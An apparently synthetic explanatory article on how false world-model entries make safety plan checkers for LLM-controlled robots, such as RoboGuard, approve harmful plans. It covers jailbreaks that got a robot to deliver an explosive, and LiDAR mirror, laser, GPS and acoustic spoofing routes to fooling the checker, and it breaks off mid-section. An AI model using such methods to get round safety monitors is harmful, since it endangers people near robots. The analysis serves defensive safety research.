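# Corrupting the world model that robot safety checkers rely on

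## How a robot plan checker works and what it takes on trust

A robot plan checker is a program that tests a robot's proposed plan against safety rules before the robot moves, and then approves, changes or rejects the plan. Engineers add such checkers to robots that plan with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model can turn a spoken request into a sequence of robot actions, but nothing in the way it produces that sequence ensures that the actions are safe. The checker runs separately from the planner, and it usually does not look at the scene itself. It reads a world model, which here means the robot's stored description of its surroundings: the objects, places and people in it and how they relate to one another. (Elsewhere in AI research the same phrase often means a neural network that predicts video.)

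A checker with correct code can still approve a harmful plan if the stored description is false. Tracing a request from the user's words to the verdict shows how this can happen.

### From a request to a list of actions

In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) arrange robot systems by how much the language model decides. SayCan (2022) is at one end, with a fixed set of trained skills. The language model scores a written description of each skill, a second learned score estimates whether the skill can succeed from the current state, and the robot runs the skill with the highest combined score. Inner Monologue (2022) adds a text report after each skill, for instance on whether it worked, before the model chooses again. Code as Policies (2023) is at the other end. Its model writes a whole Python program that queries the robot's perception system, does geometry and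 calls the robot's control functions.

The components around the model are similar across these systems. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a planning module that breaks the request into steps, a translation module that turns the steps into commands the hardware can run, the motors and grippers that carry them out, and a feedback loop that reports the new state of the scene to the planner. A plan checker belongs between the planner and the motors, where it can reject a plan while it is still text, before the robot acts on it.

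Planners need checking even when nobody is attacking them. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in simulation on 100 household instructions, each containing two to five separate tasks. On their own, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 24.6% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 38.6%. These rose to 99.2% and 99.4% with the addition of a program that simulated each plan on a graph of the house, repaired what it could and sent the rest back to the model. Most of the program's fixes were to steps the robot could not physically carry out, such as grasping an object from across the room. Its safety conditions were routine household ones, such as closing opened containers and switching off the stove.

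Attackers make matters worse with jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to make a language model do what it was trained to refuse. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), from GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, describes a case in which researchers got a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device by framing their instructions as film dialogue.

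Training the model harder does not remove the need for a checker, because the same robot action can be harmless or dangerous depending on what surrounds it. A chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as bad in every setting. George Pappas, one of the Pennsylvania researchers, contrasts this with pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Huang and colleagues use the example of the command "move forward", which is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond alignment* that robots need layered, context-aware guardrails. A program that tests plans relies on the world model for that context, so a false description there can mislead it.

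### RoboGuard, part by part

The design of RoboGuard, a plan checker that first appeared in March 2025, clearly shows how such checkers depend on the world model. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed it to keep a robot safe even if an attacker had completely taken over its planner.

Before the robot moves, a designer writes a few general rules in plain English, such as "do not harm others" and "don't block exits". The designer also describes the robot by listing the functions its planner may call, including `goto`, which sends the robot to a place, and `inspect`, which makes it examine something. Neither the rules nor the function list mentions a particular building.

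RoboGuard represents the building as a semantic map, a world model in which places and objects have names. Such a map can be a graph or a labelled grid. RoboGuard's is a graph of regions and objects, with links that show which regions connect and where each object is. The checker runs inside the robot's control loop and rereads this graph continually as the robot works.

A small office will serve as the example. It has a lobby, a hallway and a storage room, and the hallway is the only way from the lobby to the storage room. A person is standing in the hallway. The robot is in the lobby, there is a box in the storage room, and the designer's rule is "do not enter a region with a person in it". The graph is accurate:

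| Entry in the graph | Content |
|---|---|
| Regions | lobby, hallway, storage room |
| Connections | lobby to hallway, hallway to storage room |
| Objects | person in hallway, box in storage room |
| Robot | in lobby |

A user asks the robot to look at the box. The planner proposes `goto(hallway)`, `goto(storage room)`, `inspect(box)`.

Ravichandran and colleagues call a second language model the root of trust. They shield it from the user by never giving it the request, so a jailbreak in the request cannot reach it. It receives the rules, the robot's functions and the graph, reasons in writing about what each rule means in this place, and writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic.

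Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for rules about sequences. It starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as `goto(hallway)`, meaning "at this step the robot goes to the hallway". Ordinary logic supplies ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". To these LTL adds operators about time. G φ holds if φ is true at every step from now on, and F φ holds if φ is true at some step, now or later. X φ means that φ is true at the next step. φ U ψ means that ψ becomes true at some step and φ is true at every step before it. Here are four formulas applied to the planner's proposal:

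| Formula | In words | The plan through the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬goto(hallway) | The robot never goes to the hallway | Violates it at step 1 |
| F inspect(box) | At some point the robot inspects the box | Satisfies it at step 3 |
| G (goto(hallway) → X goto(storage room)) | Whenever the robot enters the hallway, it moves on to the storage room at the next step | Satisfies it |
| ¬inspect(box) U goto(storage room) | The robot does not inspect the box before going to the storage room | Satisfies it |

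The first formula is the one the office needs. Written out for every region r, the designer's rule is

G (occupied(r) → ¬goto(r)).

The graph settles the word "occupied". It lists a person in the hallway and nobody in the other two regions, so the rule has no force for the lobby or the storage room, and for the hallway it shrinks to

G ¬goto(hallway).

The formula no longer mentions a person. It only bans one action, and any later check of the plan compares action names with that ban. Such a check can't determine why the ban exists or whether there should have been another one.

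The testing is mechanical. Standard algorithms turn any LTL formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a sequence one item at a time and accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula. (LTL concerns endless sequences, so one treats the robot as standing idle forever after its last action.) The automaton for G ¬goto(hallway) needs two states, "fine" and "broken". It starts in "fine" and stays there until `goto(hallway)` moves it permanently to "broken". The planner's first action breaks the rule, so RoboGuard stops the plan before the robot leaves the lobby. A plan to inspect something in the lobby would have passed.

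RoboGuard can also try to repair a plan that conflicts with the formula. It uses a procedure called control synthesis to look for a sequence of actions that satisfies the formula and departs as little as possible from what the user wanted. In the office, it can't repair the plan because every route to the box goes through the hallway. If there were a second door between the lobby and the storage room, RoboGuard could have sent the robot that way instead.

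### What the theorem covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this last stage cannot fail in its own terms. Call the generated formula φ<sub>safe</sub>. Then for every plan that the planner might propose, the plan π that RoboGuard lets through satisfies it:

π ⊨ φ<sub>safe</sub>,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The reason is that control synthesis only releases sequences that the automaton accepts. The result needs no assumption whatever about the planner, which may be confused, badly trained or wholly under an attacker's control. That is a strong guarantee, stronger than anything one can get by training a language model to behave.

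It is a guarantee about φ<sub>safe</sub>, though, and φ<sub>safe</sub> has a history. The shielded model g produced it from the designer's rules R, the robot's functions A and the map M:

φ<sub>safe</sub> = g(R, A, M).

People near the robot need the plan to satisfy a different formula, the one a faultless translator would write from the real scene W. The plan also satisfies that formula if g translates correctly and M agrees with W on everything the rules depend on, but the theorem doesn't establish either condition.

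The first condition has already failed in experiments. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) independently reran RoboGuard against 70 adversarial instructions based on its original benchmark. The harmful outcome remained in the final plan in 5.71% of cases, compared with 98.57% for a planner with no defence. The rate rose to 10% when they let the attacker see the checker's rules, formulas, world model and verdict on each action. It was also 10% when they withheld this access but replaced GPT-4o, the language model in their main runs, with the smaller Gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

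Every harmful plan that got through traced back to a formula that the shielded model had written wrongly. In one case, from a separate set of longer instructions, the request included leaving an oven on with its door open. The model wrote G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids turning the oven *off*, so the dangerous plan satisfied the formula. The theorem held each time, but it did not prevent the harm. A false graph also introduces the error before the formula is written, but it is harder to detect. Someone who read the oven formula beside the rules and the graph could see that it was wrong, but the same check would not catch a formula that faithfully reflects a false graph.

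### The tests kept the map true

RoboGuard's own evaluation tested it against jailbreaks. Ravichandran and colleagues chose seven harmful behaviours, such as hurting people or blocking an emergency exit, and ran 210 evaluations for each method of attack. The robot executed unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases without the checker and 2.3% with it, and its performance on harmless requests did not suffer. The strongest attacker they tried got 5.2% of unsafe plans through. On a physical robot, none of 35 attempts succeeded. This is encouraging, but 35 is a small number of trials. If they were independent, the checker's true failure rate could still be as high as about 8% at the usual 95% level of confidence.

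These are good results for the problem the researchers set themselves, and the independent rerun found a similar but slightly higher failure rate. However, the attacks changed only the instruction, while the description of the scene stayed accurate. Even the rerun's better-informed attacker, who could read the world model, could only reword the request. When RoboGuard stopped a robot from blocking an exit, the graph had the exit under the right name and in the right place. The 2.3% therefore measures how well the checker works when someone lies to the planner, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from a falsified map.

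Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate world model among the limitations of their method. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, explains that a hazard missing from the description, or wrong information about the scene, can invalidate the constraints that RoboGuard generates.

### Other checkers make the same assumption

RoboGuard is a convenient example because its stages are distinct, but checkers with quite different designs depend on the scene description just as heavily.

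In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that interrupts a language model while it is still reasoning, extracts its plan so far, and passes that plan to a formal verifier. The verifier classes the plan as unsafe, safe but incomplete, or valid, and the system then lets the model continue, corrects it or stops it. They write that any guarantee of validity is relative to the task specification they supply, which includes the starting state of the scene. The guarantee does not cover errors in connecting the task to the scene, omissions in the symbolic model, or failures of perception and physical execution. Xu and colleagues also assume that the scene is fully observable, with nothing relevant hidden from the robot, which would not be true of an office with a person round the corner.

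*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) also uses LTL, here for conditions that must hold throughout a task, together with conditions for before and after each action. It takes a list of the objects in the environment as input, along with the user's request. It then uses that list to verify the plan's steps, so an object missing from the list gets no condition of its own.

A checker that doesn't use formal logic still has to trust its description of the world. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge a plan one action at a time, while keeping a record of how each action changes the scene. Its stated requirements are the plan, a trusted language model to act as judge, and the robot's current world state, including objects, their properties and the relations between them. The test plans come from VirtualHome, a household simulator that supplies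 a graph of the home with each task, so the judge never had to deal with camera errors. Even so, when six language models judged whole plans in a single pass, the best caught 95.5% of harmful plans and the worst caught 50.7%. Those misses were the judges' own mistakes, and errors in the world description would add to them.

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) goes further than most in rehearsing a robot's plan. It builds an interactive simulation of the room from the robot's map, runs the plan inside it, and uses a language model to judge the result by comparing the scene before and after. The researchers assume that users cannot tamper with this judge or with the model that labels objects in the map. One of their experiments shows how much depends on this assumption. To recreate the explosive-device jailbreak, they used a plastic toy and changed its label in the map to a bomb.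 The judge flagged plans that would set it off beside a person, even though the toy was harmless. Because the judge relies on labels, it could also miss a dangerous object that is labelled as harmless.

In GAVEL, Wang and colleagues use one symbol for the physical state of the house, which the robot never sees in full, and another for the graph the robot believes. Each action has effects and preconditions, such as being near an object before grasping it. To test a plan, the program applies the actions in order to the believed graph and stops at the first one whose preconditions fail. The formal problem requires the preconditions to hold in the physical state, but the program can only check them against the believed graph.

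The believed graph can differ from the real home even without an attacker, as a side measurement from the same work shows. A small network predicts which room an unseen object is in. Across 832 queries about homes it had not trained on, its top-ranked room was correct 47% of the time. Wang and colleagues sensibly keep the probabilities for all the rooms instead of committing to the best guess. However, they use these probabilities to plan shorter searches, and the safety test still runs on a single believed graph.

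### The threat model

A threat model defines what an attacker can and cannot tamper with. For an attack on the scene description, it is unusually narrow. The user's request is ordinary, and nobody has jailbroken or retrained the planner. The designer's rules are sensible and cover the case at hand. The shielded model translates the rules correctly, and the automaton tests the plan exactly as the theorem guarantees. The only fault is that M, the stored description, differs from W, the scene in front of the robot.

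This grants the checker much more than it would get in practice, as the oven case shows. The aim is to isolate one cause. If a harmful plan passes under these conditions, neither better rules nor a better-behaved planner nor a more careful proof would have stopped it.

Most research on attacks against language-model robots starts with the planner. Huang and colleagues sort attackers by how much they know. "White-box" attackers have access to the model's internals and all the robot's functions, "gray-box" attackers have access to some of this, and "black-box" attackers can only talk to the robot. Their survey deliberately covers only the reasoning and planning layer and leaves out attacks on perception. Someone who wants to falsify the checker's description of the world may know nothing about the planner and may never speak to the robot. They need influence over an entry in the map, whether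 through a sensor, an object's label, a written sign, a forged message or an old record that nobody deleted. The description can also be false by accident. A detector that mistakes a person for a coat stand gives the checker the same wrong graph as a saboteur would.

RoboGuard shields the model that writes the formulas from the user's words, but not from a corrupted map. That model needs the map to turn general rules into specific ones, and the map comes from a perception system that observes surroundings other people can rearrange.

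The checker can then give two kinds of wrong verdict. A false approval occurs when it passes a plan that breaks the rules in the real scene. In the office, the checker would let the robot into the hallway because the graph no longer showed the person or showed them somewhere else. A false refusal occurs when the checker blocks a plan that is safe in the real scene. An attacker who wants to hurt someone will aim for a false approval, but a false refusal is enough for one who only wants the robot out of service. False refusals are usually less harmful, but they can still put people in danger. For example, a robot standing in a fire exit could block people's escape if the checker won't let it move because the graph wrongly shows someone in the only region it could move to.

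## Which errors in the map turn an unsafe plan into an approved one

Whether an error in the map matters depends on the plan. A map that omits a person in the hallway is harmless while the robot stays in the lobby, but dangerous once a plan goes through the hallway. An exact definition of false approval therefore has to include the plan, the map and the true scene.

Let φ<sub>M</sub> be the formula that a faultless translator would write from the map M, and φ<sub>W</sub> the formula it would write from the true scene W, with the same rules and robot functions in both cases. The checker falsely approves a plan p if

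p ⊨ φ<sub>M</sub> and p ⊭ φ<sub>W</sub>,

where ⊭ means "does not satisfy". The plan obeys the rules as computed from the map and breaks them as computed from the scene. For a false refusal, the two signs swap places. The definition assumes a faultless translator so that mistakes like the oven formula count separately.

### The map supplies both the rules and the words

In a checker like RoboGuard, the map determines which rules apply in which places and which statements those rules can use. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* builds the basic statements of its logic by pairing the robot's functions with entries in the map. If the robot's only function is `goto` and the map has two regions, the only statements are `goto(region_1)` and `goto(region_2)`. No formula can ban a visit to a third region, because there is no statement for that visit.

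One of the published transcripts shows both effects. Two people were in a region called `ground_21`, and the shielded model wrote G ¬goto(ground_21), with collision risk as the stated reason. Under the privacy rule, it also wrote G ¬inspect(person_1). It could not have written the second formula if person_1 had been missing from the graph. Region names also matter, because the developers instruct the model not to infer much from generic names like `ground_1`. A building site listed under such a name might not get the ban that the model gave `construction_1`.

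In a trial on a physical robot, the researchers prompted the planner to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software had added a person, RoboGuard wrote a formula that kept the robot away from them. Until then, no constraint protected the person. The map lists what the software has found, so RoboGuard can have no ban to enforce whether a region is empty or the robot has never looked at it.

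### Four false maps of one office

With a true map of the office, the checker rejects the plan to go through the hallway and inspect the box. With any of four false maps, it approves the plan. For the fourth, suppose the designer's rule has an exception that lets the robot enter a region if everyone there has trained to work beside robots. The person in the hallway is a visitor without this training.

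| What the map lists | Formula | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Person in hallway (true) | G ¬goto(hallway) | Rejected |
| Nobody anywhere | None | Approved |
| Mannequin in hallway | None | Approved |
| Person in lobby | G ¬goto(lobby) | Approved |
| Person in hallway, with the note "trained staff" | None | Approved |

When there is no formula, every plan passes.

A person missing from the map is the simplest error, and it can happen without an attacker. The guardrail *EMBGuard* (2026) judges proposed actions against an observation of the scene. Its paper lists as a limitation the assumption that this observation captures every relevant hazard, and gives the example of a lit stove outside the camera's view. A map can also omit a fact because its format has no place for it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a description good enough for one purpose may leave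 out the information about contact, occupancy or intent that a safety rule needs.

The mannequin gives the same formula as the missing person, but it is a milder error. The map still has something solid in the hallway, so a separate collision-avoidance system might steer round it. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) models a similar difference for a car approaching a pavement. The car slows down if its vision system reports an object and speeds up if it reports an empty pavement. If a pedestrian is there, mistaking them for an object slows the car, which leaves it better placed to stop after a later correct observation than if it had mistaken them for empty space and sped up.

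When the map puts the person in the wrong room, the verdict depends on which room. Here the map puts the person in the lobby, where the robot already is. The formula bans going to the lobby, which the plan never does, so the unsafe plan passes. If the map had put the person in the storage room instead, the formula would have been G ¬goto(storage room), and the checker would have rejected the plan at its second step. That verdict would be correct, but only because the plan happens to include the storage room. A shorter plan that only visited the hallway would still pass.

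In the last case, the map places and names every person and object correctly, but a false remark about one of them triggers the rule's exception. Such a remark could enter the map through the `inspect` function in RoboGuard's planner. The function sends a question about an object to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and returns any updates to the graph. A check that compared only positions and object types with the real office would miss the error.

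### Most errors are harmless, and the rest have a direction

Most mistakes in the office map would not change the checker's verdict. If the map had the wrong colour for the box, called it a crate, or omitted a plant in the lobby, the formula would still be G ¬goto(hallway). A fact is safety-relevant if its truth changes the verdict on a plan, either alone or together with other entries. Which facts are safety-relevant depends on the rules as well as the plan. The position of the box is irrelevant to the rule about people, but it would matter to a rule against blocking exits.

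A driving study suggests that the share of perception errors that matter can be small. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same object detector at low and high resolution and passed its output to a controller that could keep speed, slow down or brake hard. Changing the resolution changed the controller's score in only 273 of 3,376 frames, about 8%. In the other frames, any objects that the higher resolution added or removed made no difference to how well the car braked.

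In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) tested three perception systems on two driving datasets and estimated how much braking or steering each error would demand. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Even the remaining share probably overstates the danger, because in one dataset about 90% of the missed cars they scored as critical were not in the vehicle's path. The percentages may differ for indoor maps and symbolic rules, but there too an error matters only if it affects a decision.

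Map errors that affect a plan checker's decision can cause false approval or false refusal. Kaul and colleagues make a similar distinction for vehicles, measuring a missed object by the hardest braking it would call for and a phantom object by the speed the vehicle would lose unnecessarily. In one recording, a phantom car stayed about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The office rule bans regions that contain people, so deleting a person from the map can only remove bans, and adding one who isn't there can only add them. Moving a person does both. If the map puts someone in the lobby who is actually in the hallway, the checker lets the robot into the hallway and then won't let it return to the empty lobby.

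The dangerous kind of error reverses if a rule requires something to be present. Suppose the robot may carry hot pans only when a supervisor is in the kitchen. A map that shows a supervisor who isn't there can get an unsafe plan approved, while a map that omits a real supervisor only stops the work. Tuning a detector to report people whenever it is in doubt is therefore not always safe. Badithela and colleagues found a related trade-off even with a single set of rules. Their car had to stop for a pedestrian and otherwise keep going. Settings that missed fewer pedestrians made the car more likely to stop correctly, but also more likely to stop when nobody was there.

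More accurate perception doesn't guarantee better decisions. Across the driving systems that Cong and Luong tested, 34% to 62% of the switches to high resolution that had any effect made the outcome worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus in the sharper image that it had missed before, but the system misjudged the bus's position and braked hard, even though the bus was outside the car's path.

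### How many entries must change

Some correct refusals are easier to overturn than others. A natural measure of a refusal's fragility would be the smallest number of map entries someone must change to turn it into an approval. In the office, that number is one. For the plan to enter `ground_21`, it is two if the attacker can only delete people, because deleting just one of the two people leaves the ban in place.

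Database researchers call this quantity resilience. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) defines it as the smallest number of records one must delete to make a true answer false. *Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (2024) applies the idea to databases stored as graphs, where a query checks whether a chain of links with a given pattern exists. A safety checker uses a semantic map in much the same way. To determine whether a plan enters a region that contains a person, it looks for such a chain, and it refuses the plan as long as one exists.

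Resilience is a limited measure of security because it counts only deletions, and an attacker may also relabel an object or add a note. In `ground_21`, renaming the region might get the unsafe plan approved even though deleting one person does not. The count also assumes that each entry takes separate effort to change. If both people entered the map through the same camera, one fault in that camera could remove both, and a count of two would overstate the security. A better measure would count the independent sources that an attacker has to corrupt.

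### A bound on false approvals

Map errors and checker errors can be combined in one inequality. Take an unsafe plan. Let e be the probability that at least one fact relevant to it is wrong in the map, and let c be the probability that the checker would pass it given a true map. Then

P(the checker passes the plan) ≤ e + c.

If an unsafe plan passes, either a relevant fact in the map was wrong, or every relevant fact was right and the checker made a mistake it would also have made with a true map. The probability that an unsafe plan passes is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these two failures, even if they tend to occur together.

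For illustration, suppose that e is 5%. For c, take the 2.3% of jailbreak attempts that succeeded against RoboGuard in simulation. The sum is 7.3%. If every wrong relevant fact lets the plan through, and the checker fails at its usual rate whenever the map is right, the exact figure is

e + (1 − e)c = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.023 ≈ 0.072,

or about 7.2%. Some wrong facts would cause refusals instead, which would bring it down. The 2.3% is also a rate per attempt, and not every attempt produced an unsafe plan, so the rate per unsafe plan is nearer 2.5%.

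The value of c varies widely with the setting. In RoboGuard's tests in an office building, removing the shielded model's written reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested RoboGuard on a simulated household robot, using five kinds of jailbreak on 300 unsafe instructions. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82.05% of episodes on average. The harmful outcome occurred in 23.85%, about half the 47.74% they measured with no guardrail. Using 23.85% for c would raise the combined figure to about 28%, but most of that would be unrelated to the map. These attackers could change only the instruction. Household hazards such as fire and poisoning also differ greatly from the navigation tasks that RoboGuard's developers tested, which may account for much of the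 higher rate.

The bound is weak because it depends on e. An error rate of 5% describes scenes that arise in some ordinary way, such as during a year of normal use, but an attacker chooses scenes deliberately. Suppose a detector misses people in 5% of images, and nearly all of those misses happen in one unusual kind of lighting. If an attacker can reproduce that lighting, the detector will fail almost every time. For those scenes e is close to 1, so the bound allows the probability of approval to be as high as 100%.

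The finding that most errors are harmless doesn't protect against attacks either, because it is also an average over accidental errors, and an attacker has no reason to cause a harmless one, such as a wrong box colour. Adding RoboGuard's 2.3% to a detector's error rate also mixes two kinds of measurement, since the first comes from deliberate attacks and the second usually comes from ordinary test images. Attacks on the map won't necessarily succeed. The risk depends on which scenes an attacker can produce and how reliably each of them fools the system, and average accuracy measures neither.

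### Four routes to a false approval

In the July survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort attacks on safety checkers by whether the attacker corrupts the observation, dynamics, constraint or uncertainty channel. They have in mind checkers that are more elaborate than RoboGuard and use a learned model to predict the next few seconds.

In the observation channel, the simplest form of map corruption, the attacker falsifies the scene description that the checker starts from. In the survey's example, a sticker near a glass door corrupts the robot's view, the checker predicts three seconds without an obstacle, and the approved path runs into the door. Liu and colleagues write that "the monitor is intact, but the state it certifies is not". The missing person, the mannequin and the person in the wrong room are all errors of this kind.

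Attacks on dynamics corrupt the prediction of what an action will do, rather than the description of the present, for instance by exploiting a wrong estimate of friction. They are mostly a separate problem from map errors. But a semantic map also contains a simple prediction, because its connections represent where the robot can go next. A false link between two regions is therefore both a map error and an error about the effect of an action.

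The constraint channel covers changes to the rules or to how the system interprets them. Rewriting the designer's rules does not involve the map, but the false "trained staff" note is in the map and changes how a rule applies, so it belongs to both channels. An attacker who uses the uncertainty channel makes the checker too confident, so it permits an action it should have treated as doubtful. This counts as map corruption only if the map stores a confidence for each entry. In many systems, the uncertainty is lost before it reaches the map. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that robots rarely pass uncertainty explicitly from perception to planning and control, and often act decisively when they should slow down or look again.

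Liu and colleagues' table of safety checkers lists the prompt and the constraints as RoboGuard's weak points. It lists errors in the state estimate for some of the older control methods, but not for RoboGuard. The office example suggests that RoboGuard's entry is incomplete.

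## False sensor readings and forged state messages

A false entry in the map can arise in different ways, which need different defences. The person in the hallway may be missing because the robot's LiDAR, its laser distance sensor, recorded no light coming back from them. They may appear in the lobby because the robot has misjudged its own position. Or every sensor may have worked correctly, but another program replaced the readings before they reached the mapping software.

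### How sensors measure the world

LiDAR sends out pulses of laser light and times how long each takes to return. The distance to the surface that reflected the pulse is

d = cΔt / 2,

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between emission and return. Distance and direction together give a point in space, and a full sweep gives thousands of them, called a point cloud. The calculation is correct only if the returning light is the sensor's own pulse and travelled straight to the object and back.

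An attacker's laser breaks the first condition. It can add points where there is nothing, or drown out the returns from something real. A mirror breaks the second. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, work out the resulting error. If a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits an object and comes back the same way, the measured distance is

d<sub>measured</sub> = d<sub>LM</sub> + d<sub>MS</sub>,

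the distance from LiDAR to mirror plus the distance from mirror to object. With a mirror 4 metres away and an object 3 metres from the mirror, the sensor reports a surface 7 metres away, behind the mirror. A mirror can also deflect pulses away from an object they would otherwise have hit, so the object produces no points.

A camera records the light arriving from each direction, and software infers which objects could have produced the pattern. Projected images, strong light and infrared sources can make that pattern misleading. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. They also describe sound that disturbs a camera's image stabiliser, blurring the picture enough for object detection to fail.

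A satellite positioning receiver, such as a GPS unit, calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If a transmitter imitates those signals, the receiver calculates a wrong position. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation from the movement of tiny mechanical parts. Sound can make those parts vibrate, and the robot's software treats the vibration as the robot's motion.

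Satellite spoofing is often accurate only to within metres, and it matters little in an office, where satellite signals are weak and robots usually find their position with LiDAR or cameras. Acoustic attacks need a source that is close to the sensor and well aligned with it.

### From a missing return to an approved plan

Suppose that the LiDAR returns from the person in the hallway disappear. The object detector searches the point cloud for a cluster shaped like a person and finds none. Sensor fusion then combines data from several sensors. If the camera still shows the person, fusion may keep them, and the error goes no further. If fusion gives more weight to the LiDAR, the error reaches the tracker, which follows objects from one scan to the next. The tracker may keep the person for a few scans in case they reappear, and then drop them. The mapping software marks the space as free and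 lists nobody in the hallway. Nothing in the map would now lead RoboGuard's shielded model to write G ¬goto(hallway), so the plan passes.

False returns added to the sensor data pass through the same processing steps but have the opposite effect. The false points form a cluster, the detector reports an object, and the map shows empty space as occupied. If the detector labels the object a person, the checker refuses a safe plan.

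Zhang and colleagues draw chains like these as graphs. Each node is an attack, an error in one part of the system or a physical consequence, and each link has a condition that must hold for the error to travel further. Four conditions are especially important on vehicles, but some of them are easier to meet when the target is a plan checker's map:

| Condition | On a vehicle | In the office map |
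|---|---|---|
| The error survives fusion | A camera may still show an object that is missing from the LiDAR data | Much the same, if the map uses both sensors |
| The attacker can control the error precisely | Weather, movement and limited knowledge of the target make this difficult | Precision can be low, because the person only has to end up on the wrong side of a doorway |
| The error continues over many scans | Trackers and filters smooth out brief faults | A brief error may be enough if the map keeps old entries |
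| The error is close to the vehicle | A distant phantom does not cause hard braking | Distance hardly matters, because an entry anywhere along the plan can change the verdict |

An attacker can sometimes bypass one of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a phantom car made with false LiDAR points. Faking an object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR is difficult, so attempts to trigger emergency braking directly with a nearby phantom often fail. A phantom farther away may still work if it lasts long enough for the tracker to accept it. The vehicle's prediction software can then forecast that the phantom will cross the vehicle's path, which causes the vehicle to brake.

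Evidence is thinnest for systems with sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues list, researchers had tested only four against such a system. Most published success rates are therefore weak evidence about robots that compare their sensors. Fusion can also fail. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, delaying the LiDAR stream by one second caused a combined camera and LiDAR detector to miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The survey leaves out systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models), so the attack chains it describes end in braking or collisions rather than in a safety checker's verdict.

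### Hidden and phantom obstacles

In their mirror experiments, Yahia and colleagues traced a false reading through most of this chain on a real electric car. The car had a LiDAR on its roof and ran the open-source driving software Autoware in a closed parking lot.

In one set of tests, a mirror hid a traffic cone by redirecting the sensor's pulses to the ground, so the software received what looked like ordinary road surface. The cone disappeared from the point cloud in every configuration tested. It also disappeared from the occupancy grid, a floor plan divided into cells that the software marks as occupied or free.

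In the other set, mirrors made a nonexistent obstacle appear. With the smallest mirrors, the detector reported an unknown object. With larger ones it reported a car, and its confidence rose from 65% to 74% as the mirrors got bigger. The self-driving test car, travelling at 8 km/h, stopped for the false obstacle at all three mirror angles tested.

The hidden cone is the closer match to a false approval, but the researchers tested only the effect on the map and did not let the car drive itself towards the cone. The mirror was also a solid object where the map showed free space, so a bumper or short-range sensor might have detected it. Their object detector used LiDAR alone, so the result doesn't show whether combining LiDAR with other sensors would have corrected the error.

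The low speed makes these results more relevant to indoor robots than most road experiments are. Offices also contain many mirrors and glass surfaces, which can produce the same errors without an attacker. Other features of the road tests are less applicable indoors. Almost everything indoors is close to the robot, and close objects are harder to fake with a laser because they return many more points than distant ones. If the robot's camera names objects and its LiDAR only locates them, a person missing from the LiDAR data may still get an entry in the map. A phantom would have to be labelled a person to trigger the office rule, but the tests produced only cars and unknown objects. A phantom that makes a car brake in traffic can cause a rear-end collision, as it did in the researchers' simulations, but for an indoor robot the usual result of stopping is a delay.

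One defence is to check whether the readings are physically plausible. A real object blocks the view of whatever is behind it, and it doesn't jump about between scans. Zhang and colleagues describe LiDAR defences that test for these properties. They find such checks most effective outdoors, where scenes contain many relations for the software to compare. But a check that looks for gaps in the point cloud would probably miss the hidden cone, because returns from the ground had filled the gap.

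Comparing different kinds of sensor gives stronger evidence. Yahia and colleagues added a thermal camera. The phantom car had the same temperature as the ground around it, and the mirror that hid the cone showed up as a cool rectangle on warmer asphalt. The method is less reliable when objects and their surroundings are at similar temperatures.

They also propose comparing LiDAR with an ordinary camera, but did not build that system. Sensors can disagree even without an attack. In the dark, a camera can miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects, so software that dismissed every mismatch as a phantom would sometimes ignore real obstacles.

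The fusion rule determines which kind of mistake is easier to cause in a plan checker. If the map lists a person whenever either sensor reports one, an attacker has to spoof both sensors to hide someone but only one to invent someone. If the map lists a person only when both sensors report one, the reverse is true. The first rule suits the office, but not the kitchen where a supervisor has to be present. Neither rule can identify which of two conflicting reports is false.

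### True objects in the wrong room

A robot measures where an object is relative to itself. To put the object on the map, its software combines that measurement with the robot's own estimated position and heading:

p<sub>object</sub> = p<sub>robot</sub> + R(θ) p<sub>relative</sub>.

Here p<sub>relative</sub> is the object's measured position relative to the robot, and R(θ) rotates it to account for the robot's heading θ. Any error in p<sub>robot</sub> shifts every newly observed object by the same amount.

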